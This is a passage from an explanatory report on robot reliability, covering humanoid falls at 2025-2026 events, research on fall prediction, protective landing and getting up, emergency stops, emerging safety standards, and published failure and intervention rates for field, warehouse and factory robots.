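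Finally, the robot itself changes as motors overheat and shut down, bearings loosen, and dust and leaking oil alter the friction in the joints. The Atlas robots of 2015 ran for hours or at most days between hardware failures, and the WPI-CMU team's robot rarely had both forearms working at once. Varying motor strength and friction during training can teach a policy to tolerate some wear, but the robot still can't take a recovery step with a knee motor that has shut down.

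### The public falls of 2025 and 2026

Only 6 of 21 robots finished Beijing's first half-marathon for humanoids in April 2025, according to BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026). All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators guided them throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). A year later, that year's winner steered itself around the course in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record.

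The Straits Times' *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides* (2026) reports that 105 teams entered the race and about 40% of the robots ran autonomously. Staff had to rescue some robots that tripped over kerbs, overheated until they smoked or veered off course. One remote-controlled robot hit a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish, and people helped it up.

Other falls happened at shows and rehearsals:

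- **January 2026:** Iron, a humanoid from the carmaker XPeng, twisted its back and fell on its face in a Shenzhen shopping mall. The company strapped it to a frame the next day, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Chinese Humanoid Robot Does a Demon Twist and Faceplants With a Thud*.
- **May 2026:** A dancing robot in Shenzhen stumbled over a step on the stage, recovered, then fell at the same spot, as Mint (2026) reports.
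- **August 2026:** A Unitree H1 sprinted off course and crashed during preparations in Beijing, according to Mullick (2026), in *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*. The World Humanoid Robot Games that month produced both records and more falls, according to Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026).
- **October 2026:** Unitree's new H2-X stumbled during a side flip, and part of its leg came off.

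A robot overheated during the Mount Tai climb of November 2026, and staff carried it down on a stretcher. The climb is sometimes grouped with these falls, although the robot did not fall. The route had more than 3,100 steps over 3.9 km. Nobody has confirmed which part overheated (de Boer, 2026, *A Humanoid Robot Got Carried Down a Mountain on a Stretcher*).

These incidents confirm that kerbs, single steps and heat still stop humanoids, but they are weak evidence of how often. People film and share falls far more than uneventful walks, and a robot doing a side flip is close to its physical limits. Reports of successes are also weak evidence. A G1 took 130,000 steps through snow in northern China, but Tangermann's article doesn't report how often it fell. The 105 robots in the 2026 half-marathon could have covered up to 2,200 km between them, enough to estimate a fall rate, but the news reports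 give neither the number of falls nor the total distance.

### Falls per hour and per kilometre

In *RPL*, Zhang and colleagues sent their G1 over a course of slopes, stairs and stepping stones ten times. A complete run was about 200 metres and took about two minutes, and any misstep ended the run. Six runs succeeded, so the robot covered between 1.2 and 2 km in total and failed roughly once every 300 to 500 metres, or every three to five minutes. Two of the four failures happened on stepping stones 25 cm wide, which left almost no margin for the robot's 21 cm feet. Buildings don't have stepping stones like these, so the robot would probably fail less often in one.

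Zhu and colleagues' robot walked over stairs and flat ground for four minutes without falling. If falls occur at a constant rate, this shows with 95% confidence only that the mean time between falls is at least about 80 seconds. The true figure may be far higher, but the test was too short to show that.

The longest average time between falls is for a four-legged robot, Spot. Boston Dynamics says Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls even before it had a learned controller, and that it now falls less often. The company doesn't give a new figure, but it could measure one with its test robots. They run around the clock, for more than 2,000 hours a week in total, and engineers recreate their falls in simulation to retrain the policy. Even with 500 hours between falls, such a fleet would fall about four times a week, enough to show within a couple of months whether an update had halved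 the rate.

Spot's record doesn't apply to humanoids, which have a smaller support area and a higher centre of mass. In OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are learning to fall well*, Agility Robotics' technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says some falls are to be expected when bipeds do real work, but he gives no rate.

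## What can be done about a fall that cannot be prevented?

When a walking robot can't regain its balance by stepping, it can still use its motors in the fraction of a second before impact to change how it lands. A fall does damage because the floor stops the robot quickly. The average force is the robot's momentum divided by the stopping time. A 35 kg robot that hits the floor at 3 m/s and stops within 10 milliseconds takes an average force of 10,500 newtons. If it folds up and rolls so that stopping takes 50 milliseconds, the average is 2,100 newtons.

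Thirty-five kilograms is about the weight of the Unitree G1, the 1.3 m humanoid on which several teams have recently tested ways of falling.

### Deciding that balance is lost

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that work alongside a robot's normal walking policy. The first is small and predicts falls. When it classes a fall as unavoidable, the second takes control of all the joints to limit the damage.

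The predictor checks the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements 50 times a second. To train it, the team simulated 81,920 walks with one to three disturbances each, such as a slipping foot, a push or a delayed sensor reading. No exact moment separates a stumble from a fall, so the team labelled the first two-thirds of each fall as safe and the last 0.2 seconds before impact as falling, and excluded the unclear period between them from training. Excluding it cut the false-alarm rate from 0.35% to 0.06% and lengthened the average warning from 0.18 to 0.41 seconds.

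The predictor wrongly classed 0.06% of stable moments as falling. At 50 checks a second, a robot makes 180,000 checks an hour, so this rate would produce 108 errors an hour. Ordinary walking would probably produce fewer errors than the disturbed walks in the simulation, and a single wobble may account for several of them. But one error is enough to make the robot drop to the floor for no reason. Limiting errors to one in 100 hours would require an error rate of about one in 18 million checks.

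On a real G1, the predictor reacted to strong pushes but not to gentle ones that the robot could recover from. Meng and colleagues report no false alarms in these tests, but they don't say how many pushes they tested or how many hours the robot walked.

Engineers can get an earlier warning by accepting more false alarms. In one study, labelling the last 0.4 seconds as falling produced a warning 0.70 seconds before impact but raised the false-alarm rate to 0.16%.

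### The descent and the impact

The protective policy was trained by reinforcement learning, with penalties for hard contacts and overloaded joints. The penalty for a blow to the head, which holds expensive cameras, or to the hands, which have delicate fingers, was 1,000 times the penalty for the same blow to a shin and 2,000 times that for one to the torso. The trained robot usually pulls in its legs so that its lower body lands first. It braces with its elbows and flips its hands up out of the way. Sometimes it turns its waist by 180 degrees, which no person could do.

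Meng and colleagues compared this policy with three simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls, at speeds of up to 4 m/s.

| Response to the fall | Peak contact force | Peak joint torque | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 613 N·m | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 402 N·m | 82% |
| Damping (motors only resist movement) | 3,138 N | 304 N·m | 56% |
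| Protective policy | 1,279 N | 132 N·m | 0.7% |

In the paper's headline results, the protective policy cuts contact force by 68.3% and joint torque by 78.4% compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk, which is a weak baseline. Compared with damping, which is easy to build, the cuts are 59% and 57%. The headline figures come from simulation, although the abstract gives them just after mentioning validation on a real G1.

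The team also made a real G1 fall by pushing it from several directions, having it step off a 30 cm platform and tripping it while it ran at 3 m/s. Peak impulse, which is force multiplied by time, was 22.1% lower than with damping. This is consistent with the larger cut in simulated force. Spreading an impact over a longer time lowers the peak force much more than the impulse, because the floor still has to stop the same moving mass. Nobody has confirmed the larger cut on hardware, and the paper doesn't report how many real falls were measured.

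Meng and colleagues say their system is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground. They expect the worst damage from stairs and ledges, where the robot would need cameras to choose how to land.

Two other teams found that going completely limp is the worst response. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) simulated falls in 162 combinations of push, walking speed and broken motor. A robot with no motor torque hit the ground hardest, carried the most energy in its moving parts and drove its joints hardest into their end stops. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that simulated robots that went limp had the highest accelerations and joint forces.

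Damping probably explains the apparent conflict between these results and the table, where a nearly limp robot did better than one that kept walking. With no torque, the joints swing freely and the body drops. Damped joints resist movement, so the legs fold more slowly and absorb some of the energy.

Rewarding a particular way of falling can backfire. When Shi and colleagues first rewarded the robot for bracing with its arms, it thrust them straight at the floor, which would probably have broken the joints. They then penalised the damage itself, and the robot learned to bend its arms into a triangle that spreads the load. They demonstrated this on a real G1 by pushing it over as it walked in place and switching to the falling policy at the same time, so they didn't test whether the robot could detect the fall by itself. They also didn't measure the forces.

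### Getting up again

The way a robot lands affects how it can get up. For example, it can't push with an arm trapped under its torso. Xu's team therefore trained one policy for both falling and getting up, starting from five videos of people doing both. In all five, the person fell completely, so a policy trained only on the videos would have treated every wobble as a full fall. To prevent this, the team joined the early part of some falls to a later part of the recovery, which gave the policy examples of people catching themselves.

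The policy uses the robot's joint and tilt sensors but no camera. On a real G1, it got up in 10 of 10 trials on a flat mat and 8 of 10 on slippery plastic sheets. The manufacturer's controller succeeded in 10 and 7, so these trials don't show that the new policy is better on such surfaces. A third method, HoST, succeeded 99.4% of the time on flat ground in simulation but in only one of ten trials on the real mat. Xu's team ran this rival method itself, but the gap is still a reason to distrust simulated success rates for getting up.

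Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a depth camera to the robot's head in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*. In simulated falls on varied terrain, the robot got up and stayed up 90.5% of the time with the camera and 71.2% without it. Without the camera, it often fell again after rising. When it started on the ground, it reached a standing position 74.3% of the time but stayed there only 60.9% of the time.

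Xu's earlier policy recovered from only 22.1% of falls in this test, although it had scored 93.2% on the uneven ground in its own paper. The two tests used different terrains and starting positions, which have a large effect on the results.

Azulay and colleagues then tested a real G1 five times in each setting. It had to stand up on flat ground, on stones and at a box, and recover from pushes on flat ground, off a raised platform and towards stairs. The camera helped most on the harder terrain. After sideways falls and diagonal pushes towards stairs, the robot without a camera sometimes got up only after hitting its upper body in ways the team considered unsafe. A count of successful recoveries would not show these impacts. Even five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate of roughly half.

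In the push tests, the team kept the policy switched off until the robot had tilted by 20 degrees. This ensured that the robot fell, but the tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the policy prevents falls.

### Checking that the robot can go on working

A robot that gets back up after a fall may still be unfit to work. A half-degree error in a joint reading can spoil a grasp, as the earlier simulations of a robot arm showed, and a bent camera mount can change every image the policy receives. The robot also needs to work out where it is, what it was carrying and whether the wine glass broke.

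None of these four teams tested such a check. Azulay and colleagues leave the problem of continuing the interrupted task to future work. The robot in *ReLoco* kept moving after its falls, which shows only that its legs still worked.

A sensible routine after a fall would start with the robot standing still and moving each joint slowly through a known range. The robot could then compare camera images of its hands with the positions measured at its joints, and take a few steps before picking anything up. It would also have to deal with the cause of the fall, or a delivery robot that tripped on a kerb could trip there again when it resumed its route.

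### When someone is standing nearby

Futurism describes a video of a G1 that lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to grab it. As it hit the ground, the robot thrashed its limbs and struck him in the nose. The video later shows him with a nosebleed.

Eren Chen, who shared the footage, blamed the training. He wrote that Unitree's robots learn "to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". That is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it, and Chen says he works for another robot maker, Booster Robotics. Another possibility is that the walking policy was still running, sending movements meant for an upright robot to one lying on its back.

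Either way, the case illustrates a problem with how engineers train these policies. If a policy earns points for getting the robot's head up quickly and loses none for kicking someone, training will favour a violent recovery when it is faster. Xu's and Azulay's teams penalise fast joint movements and sudden changes in force, which should discourage thrashing. But they do so to protect the robot and make its movements smoother, and their simulations contain no people.

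Policies that protect the robot as it falls have a similar gap. Training penalizes Meng's policy for hard contacts, so landing on a person, who is softer than the floor, could score better than landing on the floor. The policy has no camera, so it can neither aim for people nor avoid them. A robot that braces with its arms and spreads its legs may also reach farther than one that crumples on the spot.

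Engineers could add simulated people to the robot's training and penalise any contact with them. They could also limit the speed of the limbs while the robot is on the ground, or make it lie still until its cameras show that everyone has moved away. A ten-second pause would cause little disruption in most buildings. People near the robot should let it fall, although many will instinctively reach out to catch it.

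Falls are more dangerous with larger robots. A G1 releases about 170 joules when its centre of mass drops by half a metre, while an 80 kg humanoid releases about 630 joules when its centre of mass drops by 80 cm. Some models now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, which also mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a show. Makers told reporters they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, but few of these robots have worked close to people so far. At one car-parts factory, Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage.

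### The trouble with the emergency stop

The emergency stop on a factory arm normally cuts power to the motors, and brakes lock the joints so that the arm stays where it is. When a biped loses power, its knees give way and it collapses, and it may land on the person who pressed the button. Cutting the power can also produce the limp fall that did so badly in the simulations.

A controlled stop is safer if the robot still works properly. The robot freezes its arms, keeps balancing, lowers itself into a squat or onto its knees, and only then cuts the power. This takes a few seconds, during which the computer, battery and leg motors all have to work, and someone may have pressed the stop button because one of them has failed. Even if they all work, a robot that has trapped someone's hand may need to let go first.

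A biped therefore needs a second way to stop that doesn't depend on its balance program. One option is to make its joints resist movement even when the power is off. Many electric motors act as brakes if a circuit connects their windings together. The robot would still fall, but probably more softly than with free-swinging joints.

The German company Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid first tries to regain its balance after a fault, such as a knee that stops responding. If that fails, the robot folds in on itself, which would keep the fall within a smaller area than toppling over. An article in Mint gives the founder's description but no test results, and a robot with a failed knee may not be able to fold evenly.

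A robot may survive a very short power cut. In one demonstration, Xu's team removed all motor torque from a G1 for half a second, and the robot regained its balance when the torque returned.

### Standards and machinery law

No international safety standard yet covers robots that fall over without power. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in industrial settings.

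The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. The draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes robots with any number of legs, such as four-legged robots, and wheeled robots that balance.

In June 2026, the standard was still a committee draft, an early version that national bodies comment on. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are involved, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. They aim to publish it in May 2028.

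Even then, ISO 25785-1 won't apply to homes, shops or hotel lobbies. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it leaves out robots when a person remotely controls their speed and direction. For other places, the draft refers readers to ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. A revision of that standard is in its final approval phase at ISO. It will replace the 2014 edition and includes requirements for physical contact between robots and people. ISO is also drafting test methods for padded robot covers that detect contact.

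Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them, but machinery law is binding. In 2023 the EU adopted a Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. It sets general safety requirements, and manufacturers can show they meet them by following European standards that the EU has formally recognised. Work on a European version of ISO 25785-1 began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. Until the EU recognises a standard of this kind, the maker of a biped has to make its own case that the robot is safe when it loses power.

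China is moving faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They include a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. That limit makes a collision with an upright robot much gentler, but it barely reduces the energy of a fall. An 80 kg robot walking at 0.5 m/s has 10 joules of kinetic energy, compared with the 630 joules it releases by falling.

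In December 2026, the Chinese government also opened a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). Each has 18 months for drafting (72news.ru, *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость*, 2026), so they may not be ready before mid-2028 either.

Research offers limited help with this work. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

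### Wheels or legs?

The simplest way to deal with falls is to build a robot that stands without power. Dexmate, a company in California, puts the battery and electronics of its two-armed robot in a wheeled base. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says in Mint's article, "It will not fall."

That is too strong, but the physics is on his side. If the edge of a rigid robot's base is a horizontal distance b from its centre of mass, and the centre of mass is at height h, the robot tips over once it leans by more than

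θ = arctan(b / h)

A wheeled robot whose centre of mass is 40 cm above the ground and 30 cm horizontally from the edge of its base can tilt by about 37 degrees before it tips over. A humanoid with its centre of mass 90 cm up and its toes 12 cm ahead can tilt forward by less than 8 degrees before it has to step or use its arms. If the wheeled robot lifts a heavy box and its centre of mass rises to 80 cm, its limit drops to about 21 degrees. The wheeled robot could still tip over if it hit a door sill at speed or drove off the top of a staircase.

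A wheeled robot with brakes on its wheels and arms can use an ordinary emergency stop, because it stays put when someone cuts the power. It doesn't need a fall predictor or a policy for getting up. It can still run into people or drop things on them. Cobot, which makes wheeled robots, limits this risk by restricting them to walking speed and modest grip strength.

Wheels alone don't keep a robot upright when it loses power. A robot that balances on two wheels falls just as a biped does, which is why the ISO draft covers it. Four-legged robots also need power to stand, though they usually fall a shorter distance.

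Legs are worth the extra risk where a robot has to climb stairs or cross rough ground. Noble Machines is developing a biped for construction sites and mines, and argues that sending a robot into a dangerous place instead of a person improves safety. If few people work near the robot, the main cost of a fall is repairing it.

The case for legs is weaker in a hospital or office with lifts and level floors, because a biped would seldom need to climb anything and could fall on patients or visitors. In a two-storey house without a lift, one wheeled robot per floor would avoid the stairs, but neither could carry laundry between floors.

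## How often do robots at work fail or need help?

Robots stop working not only when they fall but also when programs crash, wireless links drop out or grippers miss. Measuring how often a robot stops requires a log of its working hours and every stoppage, and few companies publish one. Most of the detailed published logs come from researchers, whose robots often worked in places very unlike a home.

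Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, collected two years of failure data on 13 robots from three manufacturers. The robots' mean time between failures (MTBF) averaged 8 hours, so at a constant failure rate a typical robot had a 37% chance of working an eight-hour shift without a failure. Their availability was below 50%, which by the formula given earlier means that each failure put a robot out of service for more than 8 hours on average. In the field robots, 42% of failures came from the vehicle and 29% from its control system.

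*Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004), a master's thesis, examined 13 studies of robots for search and rescue and for military work in cities. The mean time between failures ranged from 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. Assuming a constant failure rate, a robot's chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without a failure would then range from 26% to 67%. Common problems included unstable control systems, poor wireless reception in cities, and parts that manufacturers had designed and tested for a narrow range of conditions. In one of the studies, 94% of failures stopped the robot's work until someone repaired it.

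These figures are more than 20 years old and say little about today's machines, but they are a useful baseline for the later logs.

### A submarine, a forest and a phone-packing fleet

Sentry is an unmanned research submarine whose dives typically last 12 to 24 hours. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed the crew's reports on 445 dives totalling about 5,400 hours. Nothing went wrong on 253 dives (57%). On 168 (38%), something departed from the plan but Sentry completed its mission. The other 24 (5%) were aborted.

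Thierauf and Scheutz count any departure from the plan as a failure event, including a flooded sensor, a crashed program, contact with the seabed, bad weather and a planner who chose the wrong survey points. On one dive, a methane sensor outside the hull caused so much uneven drag that the underwater vehicle Sentry became hard to control above 0.6 m/s. It still surveyed at every planned height above the seabed, but its tracks wandered, and the crew kept to lower speeds on the following surveys.

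The same log therefore shows one aborted dive for every 225 hours of work, but one dive with some kind of failure for every 28 hours. Sentry's owner might care mostly about the first rate, while an engineer looking for weak points would want the second.

Counting the failures also took judgement. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, sorted them by cause and effect from the crew's written accounts. Their classifications fully matched in only 264 of 387 cases, and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. When the classifications differed on whether a dive had failed, it was because GPT-4o had flagged a fault on a dive that still met its goals.

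Hardware faults were the most common but did not make up a majority. Software, the environment and human error also contributed substantially, so a monitor that checked only the hardware would miss many failures. Most faults were intermittent, such as a program crashing and restarting automatically. More than one in five were constant, and these were generally associated with aborted dives.

Sentry on the seabed is like a robot alone in a building because nobody can walk over to it. But it doesn't have to grasp glasses or avoid children, its operators sometimes help resolve a problem during a dive, and the crew recovers it afterwards.

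Robots in forests needed help much more often. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) sent a four-legged robot, ANYmal, on 16 mapping missions in Finland, Switzerland and the UK. It worked by itself for more than 90% of the mission time, but the safety operator stepped in 67 times in two hours and 50 minutes, or about once every two and a half minutes and every 60 metres. Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds. The operator usually stepped in because the robot couldn't find a way through or kept replanning its route without making progress.

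The team counts all operator commands within ten seconds as one intervention, which lowers the total. It also defines mean time between interventions (MTBI) as the average length of the stretches that the robot completed alone. A mission with one intervention has two such stretches, so its MTBI is about half the mission time, whereas dividing the mission time by the number of interventions would give the full time. MTBI ranged from 45 seconds in the summer undergrowth of an English wood to nearly eight minutes on a Swiss mission that needed no help.

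The averages don't show the two worst incidents. In Finland, the robot sank into a bog up to its body and couldn't continue, and a ten-second takeover couldn't have fixed that. In Switzerland, it tripped in dense undergrowth and fell. An operator was steering it because the area was too overgrown for it to walk alone, so the fall doesn't count against its autonomy.

The newest log, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), covers 96 robots that practised packing phones for most of a working day to improve the policy they shared. They completed 9,834 attempts, and the team recorded 30 fault incidents on 22 robots. Nineteen incidents began with a computer or network problem and nine with a hardware problem. In the other two, the robot wasn't ready, for example because it was switched off. The fleet lost 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours, or 1.3%, to these incidents.

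That is one incident per 22 robot-hours and an availability of nearly 99%. Carlson and Murphy's robots had one failure every 8 hours and an availability of less than 50%. Quick repairs explain much of the difference in availability. Half of the computer and network faults were fixed within 15 minutes and half of the hardware faults within 8 minutes, though one lasted 72 minutes. A single day is also too short to reveal much wear.

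Some of the faults shared a cause. When one computer ran out of memory late in the day, four robots stopped within two minutes of one another, and none of them returned before the run ended. A building that runs several robots from one computer could lose all of them in the same way.

The fault count also leaves out much of the work people did. Operators monitored the robots' safety, reset the scenes and judged whether each attempt had succeeded, about once every four minutes per robot. On average, 65 of the 96 robots were carrying out the task at any moment. Faults accounted for the equivalent of only about one of the other 31, and pauses between attempts accounted for much of the remaining idle time.

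### Where robots already work by themselves

In March 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a survey of what autonomous robots can do, excluding machines that follow a script or are controlled remotely. It rated the best available robot on each of 14 tasks. Only two tasks, picking items in warehouses and underwater work such as inspecting cables, had reached "production deployment", meaning proven commercial use. Delivering food and carrying people around large buildings were at the pilot stage.

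None of the six household tasks had got that far. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom came closest, with reasonable results in controlled conditions. Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the rubbish had significant limits even in those conditions, and cooking was at an early research stage. The survey predates Figure's announcement in September about chores in 30 homes.

Epoch's explanation is that robots can make larger errors without failing when they move around than when they handle objects. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Robots can pick items in warehouses because companies can arrange the building to suit them and keep it that way.

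The survey puts the reliability of warehouse picking at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. This figure comes from interviews with roboticists rather than from logs. The roboticists may well be right, but the survey doesn't define a failed pick, and the range is wide. A robot picking 300 items an hour would fail on average every 20 minutes at 99% reliability, and every three hours and 20 minutes at 99.9%.

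These warehouse robots also rely on people. Vulcan, an Amazon robot arm that stores and retrieves goods, calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Epoch says this is rare but gives no count from Amazon. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers, needs an employee to bring it to the right place before it can work alone.

For some other robots, Epoch infers reliability from customers' continued use. It puts the reliability of commercial underwater vehicles at "well above 99%", though it acknowledges that nobody publishes official figures. Continued use doesn't establish that a robot is this reliable, because scientists have relied on Sentry for hundreds of dives even though it aborted about 5% of them. The commercial vehicle Epoch describes may well complete more of its dives, since its battery lasts only two hours.

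### Napkins, towels and peanut butter

Epoch's strongest evidence of sustained handling work comes from Dyna Robotics, a Californian company. In its 24-hour test, two fixed robot arms took cloth napkins from a stack, folded each one four times and put it in a bin, working at 60% of human speed. Dyna reports a success rate of 99.4% and no human intervention.

All of this information comes from the company. RoboticsTomorrow (2025) carries its announcement, and SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the run as an internal test. The reports differ even on the number of napkins, with SiliconANGLE giving more than 700 and *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) giving more than 850.

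A success rate of 99.4% on 850 napkins means about five failures, or roughly one every five hours. If nobody intervened, the robot must have carried on by itself after each one, as an unattended robot has to. But by the rule used earlier for tests without failures, 24 hours without an intervention only support an MTBI of at least 8 hours at 95% confidence, and even that assumes Dyna didn't pick its best day out of several.

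Dyna's commercial work provides far more data, but on a different measure, the quality of the folded towels. According to Epoch, the company's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed a quality check, which means roughly 2,000 were rejected. The pass rate doesn't measure how often staff had to untangle a towel or restart the robot. heise online reports that Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses, but the success rate of over 99% that it cites comes from the company's internal tests.

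Results are much worse on harder tasks. Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of 15 everyday challenges, such as unlocking a door with a key or hanging up a buttoned dress shirt. He expected robots to need years to do them, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Epoch puts the company's average success rate on its Olympic tasks at around 52%. Physical Intelligence didn't choose the tasks, as it points out, so this is a fairer test than most company demonstrations.

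How often a robot fails can depend on the object it handles. Epoch reports that in laundry tasks, Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts but 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans.

The same company has tested its π0.6 policy at two businesses. A laundry robot built with Weave Robotics ran autonomously 92% of the time at Sea Breeze Cleaners, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The other 8% is almost five minutes an hour. That could be one long intervention or nearly thirty ten-second takeovers, and such frequent takeovers would require someone to stay with the robot all day, as in the forest.

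At the other business, a warehouse run with Ultra Robotics, the policy packed 165 items an hour. Physical Intelligence says that π0.6 succeeded more often there than π0.5, and that including Ultra's data in its early training made packing faster. Both results come from the company and its partners.

### Humanoids on the factory floor

Humanoid makers tend to publish how much work their robots did rather than how often the robots stopped. The *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, compiled by the market research seller New Market Pitch, lists deployments up to April 2026, but none of its entries gives a mean time between failures (MTBF). An MTBF would be meaningful only if published with the hours of operation, the number of failures and the name of whoever counted them.

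Its most detailed factory record is for two Figure 02 robots at BMW. Over 11 months, they worked for more than 1,250 hours and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a fixture with an accuracy above 99%. At that accuracy, they could have misplaced up to 900 parts, or about one every 80 minutes. The robots' forearms were a known weak point, but the entry doesn't include the number of breakdowns.

It's also impossible to work out the robots' availability without knowing their planned hours. They worked ten-hour shifts, so 1,250 hours is about 125 shifts, but 11 months have roughly 240 weekdays. Repairs may have kept the robots off the line on the other days, or they may not have been scheduled to work. New Market Pitch adds that BMW didn't make the pilot a permanent deployment, and that the magazine Fortune had accused Figure of exaggerating the robots' role.

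Agility Robotics reports that its humanoid Digit moved more than 100,000 plastic containers in about a year at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. GXO has publicly endorsed the figure, which makes it better supported than most. But it includes only successes, so a robot that dropped one container in 50 could reach the same total as one that dropped one in 5,000.

Xiaomi reported that two of its humanoids fitted nuts on a car assembly line for three hours and succeeded 90.2% of the time, with a cycle time of 76 seconds. If each cycle was one attempt, they made about 142 attempts and failed 14 times, or about once every 13 minutes. Xiaomi's chief executive called the robots "interns" who were still training.

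Figure released an uncut hour of video of a humanoid sorting packages on a conveyor belt, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Epoch notes that the robot worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed and occasionally struggled, but recovered without long interruptions. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs.

New Market Pitch says that every humanoid in a factory still needs a supervisor on site. At one car-parts plant, an Agility contractor watches Digit throughout its two four-hour shifts each day.

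### An hour without a fresh start

The hour-long continuous-run test in *Habilis-β*, described earlier, measured output as well as interventions. A humanoid picked up one object in each hand from two bins holding more than 100 jumbled items, then dropped both objects into a box moving past on a conveyor.

In one hour, the company's policy completed 124 rounds and needed about 26 interventions. Every round ended in either completion or an intervention, so its success rate was 124 out of 150, or 82.7%. π0.5, trained in the usual way on separate demonstrations, completed 19 rounds and needed 78 interventions.

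The team then trained π0.5 on free play and on recordings of people doing the task many times in a row. It completed 79 rounds and needed 38 interventions, so much of the improvement came from the data rather than the new policy. The difference between 26 and 38 interventions in a single hour could be due to chance, but the difference in completed rounds is much clearer.

The rules let staff help policies that kept failing. After five interventions in a row, staff shuffled the objects in the bins in case the pile was unusually awkward. They also refilled nearly empty bins after three failures in a row. An unattended robot would have to deal with both situations alone.

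In simulated versions of the test, a robot got better at its job but needed help more often. Training the policy to move faster between grasps raised its output from 250.5 to 572.6 tasks an hour, with a slightly higher success rate. But its MTBI fell from 72 to 39 seconds, because a faster robot has more chances to fail each hour. It still needed less help per task, with one intervention for about every six completed tasks instead of every five. A laundry that pays by the towel would prefer the faster robot, but a person on call in another building might prefer the slower one because it would interrupt them less often.

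### Why these figures cannot be ranked

The table brings together the main figures.

| System | Setting | Measure | Value | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 mobile robots, around 2003 | Various | Mean time between failures | 8 hours | University researchers |
| Sentry submarine | Deep sea | Aborted dives | 24 of 445 | Researchers and language models, from crew reports |
| ANYmal | Forests | Time per intervention | 2.5 minutes | The developers, from command logs |
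| 96-robot fleet | Phone packing | Robot-hours per machine fault | 22 hours | The developers |
| Warehouse picking robots | Warehouses | Successful picks | Over 99% | Roboticists, in interviews |
| Dyna's DYNA-1 | Napkin folding, 24 hours | Success rate | 99.4% | The company |
| Physical Intelligence's robots | Hard household tasks | Average success rate | About 52% | The company |
| Weave's laundry robot | Commercial laundry | Share of time autonomous | 92% | The companies |
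| Xiaomi's humanoids | Car assembly, 3 hours | Success rate | 90.2% | The company |
| Figure 02 | Car factory, 11 months | Placement accuracy | Over 99% | The company |
| Digit | Warehouse, about a year | Containers moved | Over 100,000 | The company, endorsed by its customer |
| Habilis-β | Conveyor packing, 1 hour | Mean time between interventions | 2.3 minutes | The company |

The rows of such a table measure different things, so sorting them from best to worst would be misleading. The phone-packing fleet alone could appear with three different values. It had a machine fault every 22 robot-hours. In tests on two other robots, its trained policy succeeded in 118 of 120 attempts, so at the fleet's pace it would fail at a task about every four hours. If every reset and every judgement by an operator counts as help, the robots needed a person every four minutes.

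Percentages also mislead because they leave out speed. Dyna's 99.4% and Xiaomi's 90.2% are about nine points apart, but Dyna's works out to a failure roughly every five hours and Xiaomi's to one every 13 minutes. Even these times don't show which company has the better robot, since folding napkins and fitting nuts are different jobs.

As with X Square's cleaning robot, the figures may leave out remote help entirely. Loki Robotics told Epoch's readers little about how well its cleaning robots performed, but it says they worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, and that many unusual situations required teleoperation. New Market Pitch reports that the humanoid maker 1X also hires people to operate its home robots remotely. A claim of "no human intervention" is therefore clear only if it rules out remote help too.

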